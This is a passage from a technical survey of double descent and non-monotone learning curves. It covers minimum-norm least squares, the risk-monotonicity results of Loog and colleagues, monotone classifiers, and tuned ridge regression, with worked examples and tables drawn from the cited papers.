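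Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by this preference for small norms, which suits smooth targets. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) supports this with a test on 3,000 MNIST images. It replaced the exact fit closest to zero with the one closest to a random point. The further that point was from zero, the worse the large models predicted, and the more the error curve resembled the textbook one. Low error past the threshold therefore depends on which exact fit is chosen as well as on the number of parameters.

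A decision tree splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average response within each final group, or leaf. In their experiment with decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow until it fitted 10,000 MNIST images almost exactly. Further leaves were then of no use, so they added parameters by averaging an increasing number of fully grown trees. The test error, averaged over five runs, rose to a peak and fell again as this combined measure of size, leaves and then trees, increased. They did the same with boosting, in which each new small tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. They added trees until the training error was close to zero and then averaged several boosted models.

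### Do these plots combine two ways of growing a model?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that such plots join two different curves end to end. They repeated the tree experiment and varied each quantity separately. With the number of trees fixed, the error was U-shaped or levelled off as the trees got more leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, the error fell monotonically as more trees were averaged. The double descent curve appeared when they first increased the number of leaves to its maximum and then added trees. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. Boosting gave the same result.

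For trees this objection is convincing. Averaging many trees is a different procedure from growing one, and the position of the peak depends on when the experimenter switches from one to the other. Belkin and colleagues acknowledged the change and called the measure of size "hybrid". According to Curth and colleagues, *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021) makes the related argument that the average number of leaves per tree describes a forest's complexity better than the total, and this average stays constant along the second part of the curve.

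Random features are a harder case because the second of the two numbers that can be increased is less obvious. Curth and colleagues find it in the minimum-norm rule. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm fit is the same as an ordinary least-squares fit to n combinations of the features, called principal components, which capture all the variation in the training data. Further features improve these n components but don't add to their number. Curth and colleagues therefore vary the number of components in the fit separately from the number of extra features used only to build better components. On the MNIST data, the error is U-shaped in the number of components and falls as extra features are added. Switching from adding components to adding extra features at a point other than p = n moves the peak, and switching back and forth produces several peaks.

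Curth and colleagues then propose a measure of size that would apply to all these methods. Many prediction rules are weighted sums of the training responses, with weights that depend on the new input. Their effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a set of inputs. For ordinary least squares, this number equals p when averaged over the training inputs. When averaged over new inputs, it rises with p up to the threshold and falls beyond it. When they plot test error against this number instead of p, the second descent folds back over the first and the curves look U-shaped again.

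However, the effective count is closely connected to the variance. If the noise in each response has variance σ², the noise in a weighted sum of responses has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For a linear fit, the effective count on new inputs is therefore n/σ² times the variance from label noise. Near the threshold, this variance is a large part of the error that the plot is meant to explain, so we should expect the error to rise with the effective count. The worked example with 100 inputs and 300 samples shows what happens to the rest of the error.

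| Features p | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess risk without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 131 | 0.69 |
| 150 | 300 | 0.62 |
| 270 | 2,700 | 1.63 |
| 330 | 3,097 | 1.48 |
| 600 | 397 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 130 | 0.04 |

The models with 91 and 3,000 features have almost the same effective count, but the smaller model's error is about sixteen times as large. The folded curve therefore has two branches, and an analyst can't tell from the count alone which branch a model is on. Curth and colleagues acknowledge this in different terms, noting that extra features lower the whole U-shaped curve as well as reducing the effective count. Their measure is still useful as a warning because, for linear fits, an analyst can calculate it from the inputs before seeing any responses.

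The stronger reply is that the analyst uses the same rule, minimum-norm least squares, on both sides of the threshold and increases only p. Describing this rule as a choice of components correctly explains why the error falls past the threshold. It also shows how to avoid the peak by using fewer components than samples, which is a form of regularisation. But an analyst who widens the model without doing this will still see the test error rise and then fall. The dispute is over whether the number of coefficients is a good measure of complexity, and Curth and colleagues are largely right that it is not.

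The objection that a plot may combine two ways of growing the model does not apply to the learning curve, where the model is fixed and only the sample size changes. A better measure of model size would not remove the rise in test error either, because the curve is plotted against the number of samples, which can be counted directly.

In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 points, while increasing the number of sensors up to 200. They modelled each map as a weighted combination of the same 100 spatial patterns, derived from 1,381 weekly maps. Here the sensor readings are the samples and the pattern weights are the parameters. Without regularisation, the reconstruction error typically peaked sharply near 100 sensors. The peak came from amplified measurement noise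 or variation outside the 100 patterns. When they removed both, the error fell to zero at 100 sensors, and when they added a penalty, the peak disappeared. Engineers often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice.

Curth and colleagues also exclude deep learning from their claim and leave open whether neural networks have a similar second way of adding parameters. Studying random features can't settle this question, because training a real network usually changes its first layer too.

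## Learning curves that rise without an interpolation peak

The learning-curve peaks discussed so far come from an interpolation threshold, either of the whole model or of a group of directions in the data. A model with a single parameter reaches its threshold at the first sample, but its learning curve can still rise at the second, tenth or thousandth sample for reasons unrelated to exact fitting.

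### A line through the origin

Suppose there is one feature x, and the data contain only two kinds of point. The point (x, y) = (0.1, 1) has probability 0.999 and the point (1, 0) has probability 0.001. The responses contain no noise. The model is a line through the origin, and least squares chooses its slope b. From a training set with k rare points and m common ones, it gets

b = 0.1m/(k + 0.01m)

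If the training set contains only common points, the slope is 10. The line fits the common point perfectly but predicts 10 for the rare point, where the response is 0. This squared error of 100 occurs with probability 0.001, so the expected squared error is 0.1. If the training set also contains one rare point, the slope can be much lower, and the line misses the common point, which makes up nearly all new data. The table gives exact values.

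| Samples n | Chance of at least one rare point | Slope with exactly one | Error with exactly one | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1009 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.1018 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.1074 |
| 70 | 6.8% | 4.08 | 0.37 | 0.1185 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 6.66 | 0.16 | 0.1124 |
| 600 | 45.1% | 8.57 | 0.09 | 0.1013 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 0.0976 |
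| no limit | 100% | – | – | 0.0909 |

The expected error rises until there are about 70 samples and does not fall back below its value for a single sample until there are more than 600.

Test error rises because a single rare point can greatly change the fitted slope. The least-squares slope is an average of the slopes that would fit each point exactly, weighted by x², so one rare point has as much weight as 100 common ones. In a training set of ten, one rare point lowers the slope from 10 to 0.83. Adding samples makes it more likely that the training set includes a rare point, and at first this outweighs the benefit of having more common points to dilute its effect. With 1,000 samples, one rare point matches the true frequency of rare points, and the fitted slope is the best possible.

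The example also depends on misspecification, because no line through the origin passes through both points. If the rare point were (1, 10) instead, every training set would give a slope of 10 and an error of zero. Noise alone would not cause a rise, because for a correct model with constant noise variance σ², the expected squared error of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of squared feature values, and each new sample adds to that sum.

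In the earlier misspecified models with independent features, the unseen signal acted as ordinary noise and caused no such rise once n exceeded p. Here the model's error depends strongly on x. Even the best line, with slope 9.09, misses the rare point by 100 times as much as the common one, and the rare point also has the most influence on the fit.

### Risk monotonicity

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) formalizes the expectation that more data helps. A learner is locally monotone at sample size n, for a given data distribution, if its expected risk with n + 1 samples is no higher than with n. It is weakly monotone on a domain of possible data points if there is some N such that it is locally monotone at every n ≥ N for every distribution on the domain. It is globally monotone if this holds with N = 1.

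Weak monotonicity allows for an interpolation peak, because a learner whose risk rises with more samples only until n is well past p could still satisfy it. Loog and colleagues prove that linear models without an intercept fail even this weaker requirement when they minimise squared loss, absolute loss or hinge loss (a standard loss for classifiers). The result requires only that the features can take any value in some small region around zero and that the response can be nonzero. They measure risk with the same loss that the learner minimises, so a mismatch between training and evaluation does not cause the failure.

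Their proof uses two points, as in the example. Let the rare point have a very small probability q. A training set of n samples then almost always contains no rare point, and with probability of about nq it contains exactly one. Let L_m be the loss at the common point after fitting one rare point and m common ones. If common points alone give a perfect fit to the common point, the expected risk is approximately

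q × (loss at the rare point when it is missing from the training set) + nq × L_{n−1}

The first term does not depend on n. Going from n to n + 1 samples therefore raises the risk if

(n + 1)L_n > nL_{n−1}

The extra sample raises the chance of a rare point by a factor of (n + 1)/n. The risk goes up unless the loss from a rare point falls by at least the same factor.

For squared loss, let the common point be (x, 1) and the rare one (1, 0). Then L_m = 1/(1 + mx²)². With x = 0.1 and a sufficiently rare point, the curve rises up to n = 99. It starts falling earlier in the worked example because the rare point there isn't rare enough for the approximation to be exact. With x = 0.01, the curve rises up to n = 9,999. A small enough x keeps the curve rising past any given sample size.

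For absolute loss, the fitted slope exactly fits whichever kind of point has the larger total |x|. In the worked example, one rare point determines the slope until there are at least ten common ones. Until then L_m stays at 1, and the inequality holds because n + 1 is greater than n. Hinge loss behaves the same way if both points have positive features but opposite labels, since no slope can classify both correctly. A single rare point determines the slope until the common points' features add up to more than its own.

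The theorem provides a bad distribution for each sample size, not a single distribution on which least squares gets worse forever. In the worked example, the error eventually settles at the best value any line can achieve. The rise is also limited in this two-point construction with squared loss, where the peak is about 25% above the error of a fit without the rare point, however small x is.

With absolute loss, the expected error can rise and fall repeatedly as samples are added. Loog and colleagues calculated it for the points (1, 1) and (0.1, 1), with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The fitted slope is either 1 or 10, and 1 gives a slightly lower expected error. Minimizing absolute error on the sample gives a slope of 1 when at least one sample in 11 is (1, 1), with ties going to the smaller slope. One such point is enough with 11 samples, but 12 samples require two. The expected absolute error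 therefore falls from 0.891 at one sample to 0.838 at 11, jumps to 0.869 at 12, falls to 0.841 at 22 and jumps again at 23. According to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022), later work by Chen, Loog and Krijthe shows that this sawtooth continues forever.

### Intercepts, penalties and error bounds

Loog and colleagues calculated a learning curve for least squares with an intercept, using a distribution on three points, and it still rose, though they had no proof for that case. The rise therefore does not seem to depend on forcing the line through the origin, which gives points with large features unusual influence on the fit.

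A ridge penalty can even create a rise. In another of their calculations, with the points (1, 1) and (0.1, 1) and probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, plain least squares is monotone. Adding a penalty that shrinks in proportion to 1/n makes the curve non-monotone. With one common sample, the penalised slope is 5, which happens to be close to the best slope of 5.48. As the penalty fades, the slope drifts towards 10 unless a rare point turns up. However, the penalised fit starts from an expected error of 0.41, against 0.81 without the penalty, so a rising curve can belong to the better method. (Ridge regression with its penalty tuned to each sample size is monotone in some standard settings.)

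More data can also increase the expected loss when the model is correct. Loog and Viering describe an example by Grünwald and Kotłowski in which a coin's probability of heads is estimated by Bayes' rule, with a prior that treats all values as equally likely. Before any flips, the prediction is one half. If the coin is fair, this is already perfect, and the first flip changes it to one third or two thirds. The expected log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, rises from 0.693 to 0.752. Averaged over coins drawn from the prior, the first flip does help. Bayesian learning is monotone in this averaged sense whenever the prior is right, but it need not be monotone for a particular coin.

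These results are consistent with the standard bounds of learning theory, under which the excess risk of a class with limited capacity is at most of order 1/√n, because a curve can rise for a while and still stay below a falling bound. Loog and colleagues do contradict a well-known textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which states that the learning curve must start to fall once the sample size exceeds the VC dimension, a measure of the class's capacity.

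### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that make the training data most probable. It is monotone in some simple cases, such as estimating an unknown mean by the sample average when the covariance matrix is known. Loog and colleagues prove that fitting a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance is not weakly monotone. Their counterexamples use data that are not normally distributed.

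Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked in *Open Problem* how far learning algorithms improve with each added sample, and whether the variance example would become monotone if the data really were normal. Three years later, Loog and Viering still knew of no result showing that correctly specified maximum likelihood yields better models with more data, although statisticians had studied the method for a century.

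Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, answered the question for d-dimensional Gaussian data with mean zero and an unknown covariance matrix. They measure error by the excess log loss, also known as the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the expected log loss of the fitted distribution on new data minus that of the true distribution, with log loss computed from the probability density. They proved that the expected excess log loss is infinite for sample sizes n up to d + 1 and falls strictly with every further sample.

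In one dimension, the estimated variance is the average of the squared observations. Let R be this estimate divided by the true variance. The excess log loss is then ½(log R + 1/R − 1), and its expected value is

½[ψ(n/2) − log(n/2)] + 1/(n − 2) for n > 2

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The true variance cancels out, so the same curve applies to every normal distribution with a known mean. The value is 0.816 for three samples, 0.365 for four, 0.227 for five and 0.073 for ten, and it approaches 1/(2n) for large n.

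In one dimension, the proof uses the fact that the slope of ψ at t is less than (t + 1)/t². Setting t = n/2 shows that the slope of the excess log loss is less than 1/n² − 1/(n − 2)², which is negative for every n above 2. In higher dimensions, the same kind of bound works term by term.

Sellke and Yin also prove a stronger property, complete monotonicity, which implies that each sample lowers the expected loss by less than the one before. In one dimension, the fourth sample lowers it by 0.451, the fifth by 0.138 and the sixth by 0.065. Sellke and Yin extend both results to Gaussian data with an unknown mean, where the loss is finite only for n above d + 2, and to gamma distributions with an unknown scale.

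Swapping the true and fitted distributions in the divergence gives a monotonicity result for many more families, including the Poisson and binomial distributions. For these families, the reversed divergence is a convex function of an average over the samples. An average of n + 1 samples is the average of the n + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one sample at a time. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, so adding a sample cannot raise the expected divergence. But the reversed divergence does not measure prediction error on new data. Under the ordinary log loss, the expected loss for Poisson data is infinite at every sample size, because the training counts may all be zero, and the fitted model then assigns zero probability to every other count.

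Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, found all the proofs. Sellke and Yin gave an unreleased prototype the one-dimensional problem, and it returned a proof for any number of dimensions. It also proved the stronger property in one dimension, which the prompt had not requested. The public model later proved the main theorem on its first attempt, without access to the earlier proof, and reproduced the other core results after three short follow-up prompts. Humans only prompted, checked and edited. The only mathematical mistake they had to correct was a reversed inequality, which did not affect the rest of the argument.

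### Why this is compatible with double descent

The theorem covers only sample sizes at which the risk is finite, and these are larger than the sample size where a peak would occur. It is therefore consistent with the peak that minimum-norm regression has on its learning curve even when the model is correct. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions. New data do vary along those directions, so the log loss is infinite. With d or d + 1 samples, the estimate has an inverse, but that inverse is so often enormous that the expected loss is still infinite.

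Least squares is monotone there too, since its exact excess risk for independent Gaussian features falls with each added sample from n = p + 2 onwards. Both risks become infinite at the same distance from the threshold because both contain the average inverse of the same kind of random matrix.

Sellke and Yin note that their Gaussian case includes linear regression with Gaussian features and noise, even when the noise level is unknown. A regression that fits its training data exactly estimates the noise variance as zero, so its log loss is infinite whenever a prediction is wrong. Its squared error is finite and may be quite low when p is far above n. The left half of a double descent learning curve therefore exists only for a loss that does not depend on the estimated variance.

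### How often measured learning curves misbehave

We can learn little from two-point distributions and exactly Gaussian data about how common rising curves are in practice. The largest measurement so far comes from *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves for 32 classification methods on 265 datasets. Each curve is an average over 25 repetitions. The main analysis uses 72 carefully selected datasets with unscaled features and leaves out a few of the methods.

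They call a curve well-behaved if it is monotone and convex, so that returns diminish. To test for a violation of monotonicity, they find the pair of sample sizes with the largest rise in error between them and check whether that rise is statistically significant, with a strict correction for the number of possible pairs. By this standard, 14.9% of the curves are significantly ill-behaved. Error rises in 9.9% of all curves, and the rest of the ill-behaved curves violate only convexity, for example because error stays flat and then drops suddenly.

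The rates differ greatly between methods. The following are for all 265 datasets, except that TabPFN v2 could run on only 210.

| Method | Description | Curves that misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted decision trees | 1.5% |
| TabPFN v2 | pretrained model for tables of data | 1.5% |
| Random forest | averaged decision trees | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | vote among similar training samples | 3.8% |
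| Logistic regression | linear classifier | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | ridge regression on coded labels | 17.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | standard neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | linear classifier close to least squares | 37.7% |
| Sigmoid support vector machine | kernel classifier | 58.1% |
| TabNet | neural network for tables of data | 74.3% |

These rates reflect several causes. Linear discriminant analysis shows the interpolation peak near n = p. TabNet's curves mostly show sudden improvements, perhaps because its default settings suit much larger datasets. The sigmoid support vector machine mainly shows "dipping", in which error rises and does not recover within the measured range. Loog and Viering explain that dipping requires both a misspecified model and a training loss that differs from the evaluation measure. More data then brings the learner closer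 to the minimum of the wrong loss. Across the 72 datasets, Yan and colleagues classify 5.0% of the curves as peaking and 6.1% as dipping.

Rescaling the features seldom helps. Standardising them lowers the overall violation rate from 14.9% to 11.2%. Scaling each feature to a fixed range makes the ridge classifier almost completely monotone, but it makes the nearest-centroid classifier worse. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might remove some of the violations.

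The 15% figure could be too low or too high. The strict correction misses small rises, and a slightly less conservative one gives 19%. But the significance test assumes roughly normal variation between repetitions, and Turan, Loog and Tax found that this assumption usually fails along learning curves. The database records error rates, while most of the methods minimise some other loss. It therefore can't show how often a rare, influential point makes a learner worse on the loss it minimises, as in the two-point example.

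### Turning any classifier into a monotone one

Keeping the old model whenever the new one is worse would prevent the error from rising, but nobody can observe the true error. A comparison on held-out data will occasionally favour the worse model, and if the old model is better, even a small chance of switching raises the expected error. Loog and Viering recount that earlier methods of this kind guaranteed monotonicity only with high probability or under extra assumptions.

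In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) solved the problem for classification by adding a little noise to the predictions and reducing it as data accumulate. Their procedure splits the training set into blocks, each four times as large as the last. It trains the original learner on the earlier blocks and compares the result with the current classifier on the next block. The new classifier replaces the current one only if its held-out error is lower by a set margin.

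The procedure adds noise using a final block of size N, the same size as the last comparison block. For two classes, it uses this block to choose between the selected classifier and its opposite, which keeps the expected error at or below one half. With probability 1/(2√N), it then discards that choice and picks one of the two by a coin flip. Since a coin flip has an expected error of one half, this can only make the result worse, so less noise means less error.

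The reduction in noise as blocks grow offsets the expected harm from mistaken switches. When the block size goes from 64 to 256, the probability of a coin flip falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. The chance of switching to a worse classifier on the larger block is at most 3.125%, and that classifier's expected error after the final step is no more than one half. The expected harm is therefore no greater than the gain from the reduced noise. The curve stays level between these upgrades because the procedure ignores extra samples until they complete the next set of blocks. For more than two classes, the procedure replaces the opposite classifier with versions that shift all the labels cyclically.

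The guarantee holds for every data distribution and every original learner, and the procedure can be applied without knowing how that learner works. The result also disproves a 1996 conjecture by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that no monotone classifier could approach the lowest possible error on every distribution. Pestov had already disproved it for two classes in 2021 with a specially built method.

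The procedure learns more slowly than the original learner. Bousquet and colleagues prove that its expected error with m samples is at most that of the original learner with some number of samples between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). With 2,388 samples, for example, the procedure uses only 597 and trains its newest candidate on 85. In the two-class version, that candidate must beat the current classifier by 32 percentage points on 256 held-out samples. With about a million held-out samples, the margin falls to 0.6 points. These constants come from a proof designed for generality and may be far from the best possible, but the procedure as written would be a poor choice for small datasets.

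The construction also works only for the error rate, because it requires that exactly one of the shifted classifiers classify each example correctly, and squared error has no equivalent. Whether every regression method has a monotone counterpart that performs nearly as well was still an open question in 2022, and Loog and Viering suggest that the answer for unbounded losses may be no.

For linear regression, a much simpler method is monotone but gives up the exact fit. *Learning Curves with Little Data* (Turan, 2026) shows that a single step of gradient descent improves monotonically with the sample size if the step is small enough. The step averages over the samples, so a rare point among n samples has a weight of only 1/n, whereas in least squares it can count as much as 100 others. But one small step may not reduce the error much. In the two-point example, a step from zero that sets the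 slope to the average of xy gives a slope of about 0.1 and an expected error of 0.98, barely below the 0.999 from predicting zero and over eight times the error of least squares at the top of its rise. Turan therefore proposes choosing both the step size and the starting coefficients from data.

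## Ridge regression with the best penalty

In the 1,000-feature problem, extra samples raised test error only because of how minimum-norm least squares used them, so a better estimator might avoid the rise entirely. Ridge regression is the simplest candidate because it adds only one number to the estimator, the penalty strength.

The theory is simplest when the penalty λ is used with the total squared training error. Dividing λ by n gives the equivalent penalty for the average error.

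### Why tuned ridge improves with every sample

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that ridge regression with the best penalty has a monotone learning curve if the model is correct and the features are independent and Gaussian. The theorem holds for all finite n and p, and for every noise level and true β.

The proof first writes the risk as a sum over directions. Let t_i be the eigenvalues of XᵀX, one for each of p directions, with t_i = 0 for directions without data. Ridge regression recovers a share t_i/(t_i + λ) of β's component along direction i and misses the share λ/(t_i + λ). Gaussian features have no preferred direction, so each direction holds r²/p of β's squared length on average. With the noise included, the expected excess risk is the average over training sets of

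Σ [(r²/p)λ² + σ²t_i]/(t_i + λ)²

The second step finds the best λ. The derivative of each term with respect to λ is

2t_i(λr²/p − σ²)/(t_i + λ)³

which is negative for small λ and positive once λ exceeds pσ²/r². Every term reaches its minimum at the same point, so the best penalty is pσ²/r² at every sample size. With this penalty, the sum simplifies to

Σ σ²/(t_i + pσ²/r²)

The last step is to add a sample, which gives X another row. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, each singular value of the larger matrix lies between two neighbouring singular values of the old one, so none of the ordered t_i decreases. Therefore no term in the sum can increase, so the risk cannot increase either.

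In least squares, a sample that adds a new direction with a tiny t_i also adds a very large term, σ²/t_i, to the variance. The ridge sum includes all p directions even before there is any data. A direction without data contributes r²/p, its share of the null risk, and data can only lower that contribution.

The result also has a Bayesian explanation. The penalty pσ²/r² is optimal under a prior in which the coefficients are independent Gaussian variables with variance r²/p, and Bayesian learning is monotone on average over such a prior. For a given penalty, the risk depends on β only through its length, so this average equals the risk for any single β of squared length r².

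Nakkiran and colleagues show that any fixed penalty larger than the best one also gives a monotone learning curve, and their proof works for any penalty of at least half the best value.

### The 1,000-feature problem with a penalty

With 1,000 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the best penalty is 10. In the proportional limit, the Marchenko–Pastur equation turns the sum over directions into a quadratic equation for the excess risk R:

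R² + [r²(n/p − 1) + σ²]R − r²σ² = 0

| Samples n | Excess risk, minimum-norm | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| 500 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 900 | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.095 |
| 1,010 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| 1,100 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The penalty makes almost no difference far from the threshold. Near it, the tuned risk is about rσ, or 0.1, and its curve shows no visible change at n = p. With 990 samples, it is therefore better to keep them all and add a penalty, which gives about half the excess risk of discarding 90.

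A penalty that is much too small leaves part of the peak. With λ = 0.1, a hundredth of the best value, the excess risk still rises from 0.19 at 900 samples to 0.50 at 1,000.

### Adding parameters

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that expected test error never rises with model size when each size uses its best penalty. In their setting, the response depends on D independent Gaussian features, and a model of size p uses p random combinations of them.

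As in the earlier models with omitted features, the signal that the model can't see acts as noise. The total noise variance is

τ² = σ² + r²(1 − p/D)

Each direction in the model holds r²/D of the signal on average, so the best penalty is Dτ²/r². (The paper prints a slightly different penalty, which looks like a slip, but the theorem holds with this one.) The excess risk is then the average of

Σ 1/(t_i/τ² + D/r²)

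over all D directions, with t_i = 0 for those outside the model. A larger model adds a column to its feature matrix, which can't lower any t_i, and it also reduces τ². Both changes lower the sum.

The earlier example with randomly ordered features had D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The next table adds the tuned risk from the limiting formula.

| Features p | Excess risk, minimum-norm | Best penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
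|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.36 | 90 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 3.17 | 74 | 0.91 |
| 40 | infinite | 64 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 1.53 | 44 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 0.85 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.62 |

The theorem depends on the random choice of features. In the prescient order, which puts the most useful features first, the model with 14 features had an excess risk of 0.08 without a penalty. The full model has a tuned risk of 0.62 in any order, because with independent features its risk depends only on the length of β. Adding the other 86 features therefore raises the error almost eightfold, even with the best penalty. Ridge regression penalises all coefficients equally, so it can't use knowledge of which features matter.

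### One penalty for two coefficients

More samples can also increase test error even with the best penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example with two features, in which every sample has one feature equal to 1 and the other equal to 0. The response is exactly 1 when the first feature is 1, and is 20 or −20 with equal probability when the second is 1. The linear model is correct, with true coefficients (1, 0), but all the noise is in samples of the second kind, which occur with probability 0.02.

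The unavoidable error is 8. With one sample, the best penalty is 0.167 and the expected test error is just below 8.157. With two samples, the best penalty is 0.643 and the error is just above 8.179. The second sample therefore raises the excess risk from 0.157 to 0.179.

The best penalty is zero for the first coefficient and infinite for the second, so a single λ must be a compromise. A training set of two is almost twice as likely as a training set of one to contain a noisy sample, so the best λ is larger. The larger λ also shrinks the first coefficient more, from 0.86 after one clean sample to 0.76 after two, when its true value is 1. Keeping the one-sample λ for two samples would be worse still, with an excess risk of 0.239. With a separate penalty for each coefficient, the excess risk would fall from 0.0196 with one sample to 0.0004 with two.

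Adding samples can make predictions worse even for someone who knows the true coefficients and picks the best λ for each training set. In another version by Nakkiran and colleagues, the two kinds of sample are equally likely and the noisy responses are 10 and −10. With one sample, the best λ is zero or infinity, depending on the sample's kind, and the expected excess risk is 0.25. With two samples, half of the training sets contain one of each kind, and no single λ suits both, so the expected excess risk rises to 0.37.

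This is consistent with the theorem, which requires Gaussian features and the same noise variance everywhere. But it shows that the best ridge penalty doesn't always make least squares monotone.

### Tests on images

The theorem also doesn't cover classification of real images, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested that case by experiment. They fitted random ReLU features to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They varied the number of images with 500 features, and the number of features with 500 images. In both experiments, models with little or no penalty had a peak in test error, and the best penalty removed it. The best penalty seemed to be the same at every sample size, as it is for independent Gaussian features.

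They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The ridge penalty for a neural network is called weight decay. With no weight decay or too little, the networks showed double descent even without added label errors. With the best weight decay for each width, the test error was largely monotone. No single value was best for all widths, so removing the peak meant tuning the weight decay separately for each network.

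### The conjecture for correlated features

With correlated Gaussian features, a modified penalty guarantees a monotone learning curve. The features can be transformed into uncorrelated combinations with unit variance, which satisfy the conditions of the theorem. Applying ridge regression to these combinations is equivalent to using the original features and penalising the variance of the model's predictions instead of the squared coefficients. This penalty requires the covariance matrix of the features, which Nakkiran and colleagues suggest estimating from unlabelled data.

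But test error can be monotone and still be high. The rescaling removes the difference between strong and weak directions. That difference made large models work well in the latent-variable example, where minimum-norm least squares had an excess risk of 0.003 with 4,000 features and 400 samples. In the same setting, the modified penalty would give about 0.90, close to the null risk.

The ordinary penalty keeps that advantage. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that, when tuned, it also gives a monotone learning curve for Gaussian features with any covariance matrix and constant noise variance. In their 30-feature example, the unregularised curve peaked near 15 and 30 samples, and the best penalty removed both peaks. The best penalty in this example changed with the sample size, so the original proof does not apply. They reduced the conjecture to a statement about random matrices and checked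 that statement numerically in many cases.

*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (Patil and Du, 2023) proves the result in the proportional limit. The features need not be Gaussian, and the response may depend on them in any way, provided that moments and covariance eigenvalues stay within bounds. The proof also requires the signal-to-noise ratio of the linear part of the problem to stay fixed as p/n changes.

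Their proof uses a different method, which fits minimum-norm least squares to every subset of k samples and averages the fits. In the limit, this average has the same risk as ridge regression on all the samples with a suitable penalty, and a smaller k corresponds to a larger penalty. In the problem with 1,000 features and 1,000 samples, the best penalty, 10, corresponds to subsets of about 905 samples. A single fit to a subset of this size has an excess risk of 0.19, and averaging the fits over all such subsets reduces it to 0.095.

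For a fixed k, the average's expected error never rises with more data. The leave-one-out argument that made the reversed divergence monotone also applies here, because squared error is convex. An extra sample also allows one more choice of k, so the expected error with the best k never rises either. The equivalence extends this result to tuned ridge regression. The result for subsets holds at every sample size, but the equivalence holds only in the limit, so the proof doesn't establish the conjecture for particular finite values of n and p.

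### Zero and negative penalties

With independent features, the best penalty is zero only when there is no noise. The same can be true for correlated features. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, compare ridge regression with a large class of methods, including gradient descent with early stopping, that rescale each direction of the training data by a continuous function of its eigenvalue. They show that when there is noise and all directions have positive variance, tuned ridge is the best method in the class exactly when the squared coefficients are, on average, equally large in strong and weak directions. The best penalty is then pσ² divided by the squared length of β.

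For p above n, minimum-norm least squares is the best in the class only if the coefficients are spread in this way and there is no noise. Stark and colleagues distinguish this from benign overfitting, which is a much looser standard because a fit can predict well without being the best available. This condition also doesn't determine when zero is the best ridge penalty. If the coefficients are uneven, some other method in the class beats ridge regression with any positive penalty, but the best ridge penalty can still be zero or even negative.

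A negative penalty makes sense when the fit already shrinks the coefficients too much. When p exceeds n, the self-induced penalty μ does this. With an explicit penalty λ, the equation for μ becomes

λ/μ + Σ s_i/(s_i + μ) = n

so a negative λ lowers μ. The formulas for bias and variance keep the same form.

In the earlier example with 100 samples, five strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the weak directions acted like a ridge penalty of about 100. This halved the strong coefficients, which carried the signal. If the signal strength is 1 and σ² is 0.1, the excess risk is 0.26 without an explicit penalty. The best explicit penalty is about −74, which cancels roughly three quarters of the implicit one. The fit then recovers 81% of each strong coefficient, and the excess risk drops to 0.07.

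The best penalty depends on both the noise and the position of the signal. In this example, it becomes positive once σ² exceeds about 7.6 times the signal strength. If the same 10,005 directions had equal coefficients, the best penalty would be positive at any noise level, because the rule for evenly spread coefficients would apply.

Negative penalties have a strict lower limit. For p above n, the fit breaks down when λ reaches minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, or about −81 in the example. Near this limit, the fit magnifies noise as it does at the interpolation threshold. *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) derives the corresponding limit for p below n, where the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX sets it. In that case, a negative penalty multiplies the coefficient in every direction by a factor greater than 1, and the factor is largest in the weakest directions. The effective number of parameters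 therefore exceeds p, and it grows without bound as λ approaches the limit.

Kim and Oh present negative penalties as a correction for methods that start from a conservative amount of shrinkage. Ordinary least squares with a correct model has no shrinkage to undo when p is below n, so making the total penalty negative would add bias and variance.

### Choosing the penalty from data

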